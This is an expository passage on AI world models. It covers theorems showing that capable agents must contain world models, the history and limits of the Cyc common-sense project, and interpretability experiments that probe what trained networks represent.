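Touchette and Lloyd later proved a related result. They compared controllers that observe the environment with controllers that act blindly, and measured the difference by how much information the controller's action carries about the environment's state. A LessWrong post on how much information an optimal policy contains calls the result suggestive but simplified. The result covers a single time step and a single goal, reducing disorder, and it concerns the environment's current state rather than what the environment will do next.

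### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from an agent that is competent at many goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. This last condition excludes environments with irreversible changes, such as a kitchen where an egg can be broken.

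A simple goal is a condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. An agent can meet a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

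The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, if the best robot mends the kettle 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition depends only on performance, so the result applies to any architecture and training method.

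Suppose the kettle's switch sticks, and each press works with a fixed probability P. An experimenter gives the robot a composite goal that it can meet in one of two incompatible ways. The robot must raise one arm and then press the switch 50 times, resetting the kettle after each press. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the switch works at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the switch works more than k times. The robot cannot affect how often the switch works, so it does best to choose the more likely outcome, and the arm it raises first shows which one it chose.

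The experimenter repeats the offer with increasing values of k. If P is 0.7, the median number of successes in 50 presses is 35. An ideal robot therefore raises its right arm for every k up to 34 and its left arm from 35 onwards. The experimenter divides 35 by 50 and recovers the probability of 0.7. By doing this for every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter recovers the whole transition function without looking inside the robot.

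An imperfect robot gives nearly the same answer. With δ = 0.1, it must still change arms at exactly 35, because changing one step earlier or later would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth. With δ = 0.5, it could change at 34, 35 or 36.

In general, the error of the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty presses require a goal of depth 101, with one sub-goal for the opening movement and two for each press. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075.

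Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9 and goals of depth 1,001, the maximum error for P = 0.5 is about 0.071. A robot that does very badly at long tasks can therefore contain as accurate a model as one that does well at shorter tasks.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. When P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P itself. Suppose the switch gives an electric shock once in every hundred presses on average. A series of 50 presses will produce no shock about 60% of the time, so the robot bets on "at most k shocks" for every k, including zero. A robot that treated shocks as impossible would make exactly the same bets. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate may need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. For a family with a faulty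 kettle, the rare events missing from such a model could matter most.

A second theorem in the paper covers agents whose goals all concern the result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. In a world where actions do make a difference, an agent with immediate goals has to learn, for example, which button is most likely to produce hot water, but not how likely. It needs the probabilities when it has to combine several steps. This also explains how a constant policy can satisfy the good regulator theorem.

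### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then gave the agents goals of various depths and used a simplified version of the procedure to reconstruct the transition function from the agents' choices.

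The agents broke the theorem's central assumption, because however long they had trained, they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The procedure still worked fairly well. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and then levelled off. For agents trained for 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because 500 steps allow about five tries of each combination of state and action, so these agents had little more knowledge for the procedure to recover.

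These results support the procedure more than the claim that agents need models. Every agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, so there was certainly a model to find, although the procedure had access only to the agents' choices. Recovering an accurate model from agents that had learned without an explicit one would be a harder test of the challenge to Brooks.

The procedure takes a lot of work even in the experiment's tiny environment, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, each needing its own series of questions. A kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. Richens and colleagues hope developers will eventually extract models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans for safety, but they say this will require more scalable algorithms.

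### Agents that gamble and agents that cannot see

The original theorem assumes that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds half the time, whatever k and P are. The best possible success rate is at most 1, so the coin-tosser always achieves at least half of it, even though its choices reveal nothing about the switch. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below ½. The experimenter then records how often the robot chooses each arm and looks for the value of k at which its preference changes. The resulting bound is looser. For 50 presses, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the maximum error rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12.

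Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals allow a huge number of alternatives, because a switch can work 35 times out of 50 in so many different orders. His goals have only two, such as "the switch works three times in a row" and "the switch fails once". If P is 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so an ideal robot bets on the successes. The probability of four successes in a row is only 0.24, so it then bets on the failure. These two choices imply that P is between 0.68 and 0.73. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original bound. So even an agent less versatile than Richens and colleagues assumed must contain a model.

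The result for agents that cannot see the full state is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A completely blind robot would therefore have to contain an accurate model of the kitchen. The goals have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the kettle and press the switch as often as the goal requires. The only decision that takes skill is the opening bet. The robot needs the correct probabilities to bet well, but it may then achieve the goal without ever finding out.

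Cifuentes concedes that this depends on defining the goals by the true state of the kitchen. If the goals refer only to what the robot can observe, a blind robot can be optimal without knowing anything about the kitchen. He also notes that the result might fail if the robot had to hurry. These are serious concessions, because people usually judge a robot by results that someone can observe within a reasonable time.

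In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handles hidden states more naturally, by having the agent bet on its future observations. An agent with a low average loss on these bets must usually choose correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely than the other. But a simple bet shows only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not, so even a perfect bettor can make the same choices in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, the experimenter has to offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds.

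Nayebi also objects to the worst-case assumption in the original theorem, under which a single complete failure makes the bound worthless. He replaces it with an average over the test goals and proves a similar result for environments the agent can fully observe. This gives a theoretical reason why the procedure could work on the DeepMind agents, which failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

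His results also cover memory. Suppose the kettle is cold and the switch is on. In one case the robot remembers that the plug worked in another socket, and in the other it remembers that the whole house lost power. The robot sees the same thing in both cases, but it should make opposite bets on whether a new fuse will help. If its memory merges the two histories, it must lose at least one of the bets. Good performance therefore requires a memory that distinguishes such cases.

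### New goals and new environments

The theorems by Richens and colleagues and by Cifuentes concern an agent that faces new goals in an unchanged environment. Earlier, in 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a sufficiently large set of changes in the environment itself must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what causes what.

Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new tasks. Suppose the kettle's indicator light always comes on at the same moment as its heating element. The transition function records that pressing the switch produces both light and heat, which is enough to plan for any goal involving either. It does not specify whether the current must pass through the light to reach the element. The robot does not need to know this while the kitchen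 stays the same, but if the bulb burns out, the kettle will work only if the current can reach the element without passing through the light.

In the 2024 result, the agent receives information about which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent enters one of several domains and must work out from experience which one it is in. For example, a robot might have to repair a kettle that has a blown fuse in one kitchen, and an otherwise identical kettle that has a burnt-out element in another. In both kitchens the robot ends up at the workbench with the kettle in front of it, but the right repair is different.

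Yamin and colleagues prove that if one policy does nearly as well as possible in both kitchens, the robot's memory at the workbench must differ between them. Suppose the right repair is worth one point more than the wrong one, the robot always reaches the workbench, and delays barely reduce its score. If its memory were the same in both kitchens, it would choose the fuse with the same probability and lose at least half a point on average in one of them. If it loses at most 0.1 points in either kitchen, its memory distributions in the two kitchens must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

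This requirement is modest, because two kitchens can have quite different transition functions and the robot may still treat them as the same if the same actions are good in both. Separating memories therefore does not amount to modelling either kitchen. Yamin and colleagues do show that the local transition probabilities can be recovered from memory under the stronger condition that the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of extra goals. But they choose those goals so that the values are predictions of the next state, so the condition is already close to the conclusion.

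Their domains also share one set of states and one set of actions, so they are more like a hundred kitchens with different hidden faults than like a kitchen, a motorway and a chemistry laboratory.

### How broad the model has to be

The original theorem can be applied to many domains by treating the whole world as a single environment in which kitchens, motorways and laboratories are regions. An agent competent at goals in all of these regions would then have to contain a model of them all. The argument is valid, but it assumes an agent that nobody has built, in a finite, fully visible world where the rules stay fixed and every change can be reversed.

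The proof works on one transition at a time. To recover the probability that the switch works, the experimenter uses only goals about that switch. The theorem therefore requires a model only as broad as the agent's competence. A robot that can achieve varied, multi-step goals with kettles must contain a model of kettles, but it need not contain anything about washing machines. Nayebi puts the point as "Necessity is task-relative". This agrees with Grimm and colleagues' finding on value equivalence that a model has to be completely correct only if it must serve every purpose.

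A good average score over many domains is weak evidence that an agent has modelled any particular small one. Suppose Nayebi's tests come in groups, such as kitchen tests and motorway tests, and the agent's average loss over all of them is 1%. In some cases, its memory may merge two histories that call for opposite bets, one on an event with a probability of at least 75% and the other on an event with a probability of at most 25%. If kitchen tests make up half the total, Nayebi's bound implies that at most 6% of kitchen cases can be like this. If they make up only 1%, the bound is 300%, so it rules out nothing.

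The theorems also do not settle whether a broad model must be a single model. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would also work on a hundred specialists and a dispatcher, as long as the dispatcher sent each goal to the right specialist. The combined choices would reveal a model of every domain, though no single network would contain all of it. Drexler's collection of services could satisfy the theorem this way.

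The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model. The paper appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need". A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would make no predictions. Zhu cites this broad usage as one reason the term "world model" remains ambiguous. Researchers who probe a network's activations look more specifically for an internal representation that influences what the network does.

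Richens and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to avoid world models and build them explicitly, since every route to a general agent involves learning one. This does not quite follow, because if a model-free agent learns the necessary knowledge anyway, its developers could just as reasonably keep training it without an explicit model. The case for an explicit model has to rest on its other advantages, such as needing less data or being easier to inspect and reuse for new goals.

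Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that generality must be difficult to achieve. If a general agent necessarily contains an accurate model, then training the agent is at least as hard as learning that model, and possibly much harder. They expect reliable performance on long tasks only in domains where it is feasible to learn how things work and to plan far ahead. Supporters of specialised systems could cite this, since a single appliance is easier to model than a city. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), a later paper Richens worked on, examines the limits of using language models as full world models. It turns to partial models, built around the actions a situation makes possible, to make an agent's search for a plan more efficient.

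Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning on the job where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance. The theorem barely applies to such agents. In its test goals, the robot has to place its bet before it first presses the switch, so it cannot try the real kettle first. A robot that knew nothing about the switch and tried it twenty times before betting might do very well, but it would fail the theorem's test of competence because its opening choices would be guesses. Most families would not mind the twenty presses, and Goldfeder and colleagues, who measure a system by how quickly it learns something new, would count them as part of the robot's skill. Brooks could say that the robot was using the world as its model.

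## Hand-written models of common sense, from Cyc onward

The theorems on versatile agents show that such an agent must contain a model, but not how to build one. For several decades, many researchers tried the most direct method, asking people what they knew and writing it down as rules. They did this for single trades, and in one forty-year project they tried to do it for everything.

### Rules for one trade

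An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. In an evaluation published in 1979, eight outside specialists rated treatment plans for ten patients without knowing who had proposed them. They judged MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, while the rates for five Stanford medical faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

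Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, but XCON was a commercial success. It worked out which components the computer manufacturer DEC had to include in each customer's order. This saved $40 million a year, according to Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a long archival history of the attempt to go beyond such systems.

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their subject. If a user told a medical program that a rusty car had reddish spots, it might diagnose measles, because none of its rules covered what kinds of things can fall ill. Joining several systems didn't solve the problem, since each simplified the world in its own way.

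### Forty years of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought AI programs needed common sense. He had already written two programs that searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, and both made promising discoveries but then stopped finding new ones. According to Liu, Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck in this way because they can draw analogies from a vast store of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

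Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a program can't learn much by reading until it already has a good deal of common sense. For example, if a program reads that the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, it needs to know something about police and demonstrators to work out that "they" means the police. If the verb were "advocated", "they" would mean the demonstrators. Lenat therefore planned to "prime the pump" by entering about a million rules by hand. After that, Cyc would learn by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments.

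The Cyc team started with encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that Cyc lacked the knowledge that the articles left out. One early test was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." A reader needs to understand death, time and war, and why a general might mourn an enemy.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc employees wrote its rules. An employee would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. The answer is that horses have heads and barns do not. The employee would generalise this to "animals have heads", then add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life, and does not share it with another animal. Every such rule had exceptions, and the employee had to write each exception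 in a formal language.

Good generalisations saved a great deal of work. The team would have needed about a hundred million rules to tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, they linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

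Even so, the work took far longer than planned. Liu collected Lenat's forecasts from his papers, talks and interviews, so they can be compared with what happened.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 150 person-years to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles | The team changed its target, and the project eventually took about 2,000 person-years |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge for Cyc to learn by reading by 1995 | In 1995 Lenat hoped for this within ten years |
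| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | About 30 million by 2022 |

Liu puts the total cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat and Marcus give a more favourable account. They describe a working system that can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds and show the source of every step. But they concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that it handles English less well than a chatbot does. In 2023, Cyc's staff were still checking every rule by hand.

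Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was marketing the system to banks and other firms. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" to look for candidates for clinical studies. Cyc also powered a database of terrorist groups and attacks, and a game in which children learn arithmetic by correcting a computer character's mistakes. Liu argues that all known commercial uses rely on standard methods that firms such as Oracle and IBM also sell, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

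### Why common sense is hard to write down

In Lenat's best-known example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Almost every common-sense rule like this has exceptions. For example, people's hearts, unlike their noses, are usually hidden, but they can be seen during heart surgery.

The team first dealt with exceptions by giving each rule a numerical degree of certainty, as the builders of MYCIN had. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they could make one rule override another only by adjusting the later decimal places. They dropped the numbers, made the rules hold by default, and had Cyc compare the arguments for and against each conclusion. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, and that most people in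 Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc follows the more specific argument and infers that Fred speaks Basque.

Meaning and truth also depend on context. The word "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" but a writing tool in "the pen is in the box". You can't see anyone's nose in total darkness, and there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in real life. To reuse a rule safely, a program has to check assumptions that the rule's author may never have thought to state, such as that the lights are on.

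Another obstacle is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A rule that pressing a kettle's switch heats the water does not establish whether the kettle is still on the worktop afterwards or the fridge is still shut. In a kitchen with 30 facts and 20 possible actions, an engineer might need up to 600 statements about which actions affect which facts, and nearly all would record that nothing changes.

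The obvious remedy is a default that facts stay the same unless a rule changes them. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the 1980s that this can go wrong. In a kitchen version of their example, a robot plugs in a kettle, waits a minute, and presses the switch. We expect the water to heat up, but the rules also allow the kettle to come unplugged during the wait, so that the water stays cold. Either way, exactly one fact changes after the kettle is plugged in, so the default gives no reason to expect hot water. Logicians later found ways to require a cause for every change, but someone still has to write down the causes.

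Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue remains a statue after it melts. As Liu recounts, its developers had entered the fact that bronze is still bronze when liquid, but hadn't thought to add a rule about what melting does to statues.

People also use "frame problem" in a broader sense, for the difficulty of deciding which facts matter. A description of a car accident could include the drivers' hair colour and the position of every blade of grass. A person or program describing the accident has to leave out nearly all such details without examining them first.

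Even when the right rules are available, long inferences are expensive. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person watching their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? One of the rules that Cyc needs is that people love their children, which in logic is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the rule applies to every pair in which x is a person and y is x's child. Cyc also needs the rules that a daughter is a child, that a first step is an achievement, that achievements by people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. To prove that the person is smiling, Cyc starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, which takes about half a dozen steps. But if ten rules could apply at each of six steps, there would be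 a million possible chains to search, and Cyc has tens of millions of rules.

Errors also accumulate over a chain of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of six steps is right about 94% of the time, and a chain of a hundred about 37%. This is why Lenat and Marcus call Cyc's conclusions strong arguments rather than proofs.

Finally, symbols have to be connected to the things they stand for, a challenge the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. If someone replaced each of Cyc's terms with a different meaningless code, all its inferences would still work. The rules relate "kettle" to "water" and "heat", but a robot can't use them alone to find the kettle in its camera image. Lenat thought that an intelligent system didn't need a body. A system that answers questions about hospital records can manage without one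 by linking its terms to columns in a database, but a household robot can't. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

### How Cyc became more specialised

Lenat's team first tried to put all its assertions into one large pool, with as few assumptions about context as possible. It later divided the pool into contexts, or "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. The assertions within a microtheory should agree with each other, but they can contradict those in other microtheories. Lenat compared the result to a suit of armour, in which small rigid plates make up a flexible whole. Cyc has contexts for weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping, and by 2023 the team had named about 10,000 of them.

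The team also stopped looking for a single correct theory of difficult subjects such as time, space and causation. They wrote several theories of time, each handling some common cases. Such a theory could be useful without answering questions philosophers have argued about for millennia.

This made the rules easier to write and use, because the author of a rule about 2023 didn't have to repeat the date. But someone now had to decide where each rule belonged. Liu quotes a 2010 study in which researchers found that choosing the right microtheory could easily take a trained specialist several minutes.

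Cyc's reasoning became specialised too. No known logical language is expressive enough for everyday speech and also allows fast and complete inference. Lenat kept the expressive language and gave up completeness, so Cyc can miss conclusions that follow from its rules. To make Cyc fast enough, the team stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a separate reasoning program for each common type of problem. There were 20 of these programs by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

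One of Cyc's specialised programs handles relations that form chains, such as being located inside something. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program would have to go from the city to the state, the country, the planet and so on. The specialised program works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Another program balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team would show its reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoided so many steps, and often turn their answer into another program.

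The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. In about 2013 his team turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

Cyc therefore stored general knowledge but used increasingly specialised methods to reason with it. This resembles the specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues allow within a broad system. Cyc was an attempt at a general model in the sense used earlier, but never a general agent, because its engineers had to adapt it to each new application. Some of this adaptation may have replaced the common-sense reasoning altogether. Liu quotes anonymous former employees who said that programmers often got projects to work with hand-built algorithms, while Lenat believed that Cyc was deriving the answers from general principles. Liu treats these accounts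 as unverified.

### Larger collections with less logic

Later projects made common sense easier to collect by giving up most of the logic. ConceptNet, which grew out of an MIT project that asked volunteers for everyday facts, links words and short phrases with labelled relations, so "kettle" might be linked to "boiling water" with the label "used for". ATOMIC, released in 2019, has about 877,000 descriptions of the likely causes and effects of everyday events. If X mends Y's kettle, for example, Y will probably feel grateful.

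Contributors to these collections can write ordinary English, but a program can't safely combine their statements into long arguments. If one link records that pigs live in a pen and another that a pen contains ink, the program could conclude that pigs live in something that contains ink. Cyc avoided this by giving each meaning of a word its own term.

Other researchers extracted statements from text automatically. *TransOMCS* has 18.48 million statements, and *CausalBank* has 314 million pairs of causes and effects, about ten times as many entries as Cyc. But *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), by Peter West and colleagues, points out that such collections are noisy. It also points out that the kind of knowledge in ATOMIC rarely appears in ordinary text, which was Lenat's argument for writing common sense down by hand.

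West and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3, write the common-sense statements instead of people. They gave it an event and a type of relation, such as what a person would want afterwards, and it completed the statement. A second model, the critic, filtered out statements that were probably wrong. The final collection, ATOMIC-10X, was about ten times the size of the human-written one. When the critic was strict, human raters accepted a larger share of the generated statements than of the human-written ones.

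A more accurate collection is not necessarily more useful. *CAR* (2023) tested this by training models to answer common-sense questions and evaluating them on five benchmarks they had not trained on. Models trained only on ATOMIC-10X did no better than models trained on the original ATOMIC, at any of the several levels of filtering tried. The researchers concluded that the amount of knowledge was not the critical factor. The paper also used more abstract versions of ATOMIC's statements, which is closer to how Cyc's developers turned a fact about horses into one about animals.

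If a language model can write such a collection, a developer may prefer to ask the model directly. Much of the research has therefore moved to the concepts inside trained networks and to programs that a language model writes to model a single situation.

### What failed

The slowness of hand-coding is the simplest explanation of Cyc's failure, but it can't be the whole explanation unless Lenat's estimate of how many facts Cyc needed was far too low. In the early 1990s he expected Cyc to start learning for itself at about 10 million facts, and it eventually had three times as many. Hand-coding did make Cyc expensive, and GPT-3 wrote millions of statements at a tiny fraction of the cost.

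The formal language is a more likely cause. Cyc could turn its own statements into stilted but readable English, but turning English into formal statements was much harder. Liu cites a 2006 test of a method developed at Lenat's company to do this, in which human reviewers judged only about half of the resulting statements correct. As long as this translation was unreliable, Cyc could not learn by reading, however much knowledge it had stored.

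Trained networks, meanwhile, overcame the obstacle that had convinced Lenat to write everything by hand. By about 2019, language models could resolve around nine in ten of a standard set of ambiguous pronouns like the one in the sentence about the police, without anyone first writing them rules about police and demonstrators. Critics disputed whether this showed common sense or an ability to exploit patterns in the wording.

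Symbols can still be useful, since Cyc's logic worked well once somebody had expressed a problem in it. Cyc failed at the earlier step of translating everything a person might say into that one formal language.

There is less evidence that breadth was the problem. The best evidence in favour of breadth comes from the Cleveland Clinic project. According to Lenat, the team had to add about 120,000 assertions, or 0.5% of the total, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' queries were already there. If so, knowledge entered for other purposes was useful in cardiology. But the figure does not show that a program written only for cardiology would have needed all those assertions or performed worse.

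In 1995 Lenat asked how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense. He answered that nobody knew and that the question would be settled empirically. Twenty years later, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to the approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Without a direct comparison, Cyc is good evidence of how much effort one method takes, but it gives little evidence about whether a general model is better than a specialised one.

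### The case for Cyc's aim

Marcus nevertheless joined Lenat in 2023 to argue that Cyc still had something to offer. They started from the claim that language models are trained to give plausible answers, not correct ones. They reported that ChatGPT could not answer whether Romeo dies during the play, although it had just written that he kills himself at the end. Such examples date quickly as models improve, but their argument about explanations is more durable. Cyc can list every rule behind an answer and where each rule came from, so a doctor who disagrees can find the faulty step. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it.

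They describe a medical research project in which this was useful. A statistical search had found many links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably accidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one case it connected a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check against the records.

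Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a language model's claims. It could also generate billions of training statements that people rarely write down because they are obvious, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language.

Liu objects that this last suggestion contradicts what Lenat had said for decades. Lenat had insisted that translation requires common sense and that networks trained on text have none, yet he now hoped that such a network would do the translating. The contradiction is a little weaker than Liu suggests, because Lenat and Marcus wanted only a rough draft that Cyc would then correct. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its answer looked nearly right at first glance but wrongly represented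 the date as what touched the object.

Others value the ambition more than the method. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it himself. Wolfram, who built his own computational language, thinks Cyc shows that capturing the world in a formal system takes more than logic. In his view, it was reasonable to want one broad formal description of the world, but Lenat tried to write it with tools that had changed little since Aristotle and Leibniz.

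## Tests of what trained networks have learned about the world

Researchers have to run experiments to find out what a trained network has learned, because the network is a long list of numbers, none of which a person wrote. With Cyc, anyone could look up whether it had a rule about horses, for example.

Tests of what trained networks have learned about the world mostly use two designs. In one, researchers look inside the network for a pattern that tracks some fact about the world, change the pattern, and see whether the output changes to match. In the other, they check only whether the outputs could all have come from one coherent world.

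Suppose a network predicts what will happen next in a kitchen. In the first design, an experimenter would look for an internal pattern that appears whenever the kettle's fuse has blown, insert it when the fuse is sound, and check whether the network then predicts cold water. In the second, the experimenter would describe two different afternoons that both end with a blown fuse and check whether the network makes the same predictions after each. Like the second design, Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only behaviour, but it needs an agent with goals, and most of the networks in these experiments only predict the next item in a sequence.

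### A board inside a list of moves

The first design became popular through the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of GPT only on lists of moves, without the rules or a board, and represented each square by an arbitrary symbol.

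After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that take the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) and predict whether a given square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with one extra layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best point in the network. On an untrained network, these probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so they could not have been working out the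 board from the moves by themselves.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for it changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the representation did affect the output.

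Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe does work on the same network if it is trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't combine the two facts correctly. A probe may therefore fail simply because the experimenter described the world in the wrong terms.

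Even a successful probe leaves open how the network works out the board. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argues that an Othello network does this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. A probe would read out much the same board if the network used one general procedure instead.

### Concepts that many tasks share

Language models can show whether a network uses one concept for several tasks, which an Othello network can't because it has only one task. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model represented smallness and the idea of an opposite with largely the same internal features in all three languages, and used other features to select the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the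 model gave the word for "cold" in each language.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader study. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations h alters the model's final layer at the current word and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, which turns any activation into a ranked list of words:

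lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to score every word in its vocabulary, "norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes whatever the model was about to do with a concept on any one occasion.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "Jacobian lens" often produced words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". The lens also showed the model detecting a bug in some code and identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence, so one format covered very different subjects.

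Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word patterns. A social-media summary of the work, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, gives the example of France. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The lens also lets an experimenter swap the strengths of two words in an activation, such as France and Japan, and leave the rest unchanged. If the model uses one representation of the country to answer questions about all three, the swap should change all three answers.

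When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and drew many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to the summary, the model also doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts. The J-space seems to let many specialised parts of the network share small pieces of information, rather than serve as a single map of the world. The concept "France" is shared, while the knowledge that Paris is its capital seems to be stored elsewhere.

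The lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so this work does not show that they are as general as those inside it.

### Good directions from a bad map

The second design addresses a weakness in the obvious test of checking whether a network's next prediction is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a version of Connect 4 to show this weakness. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

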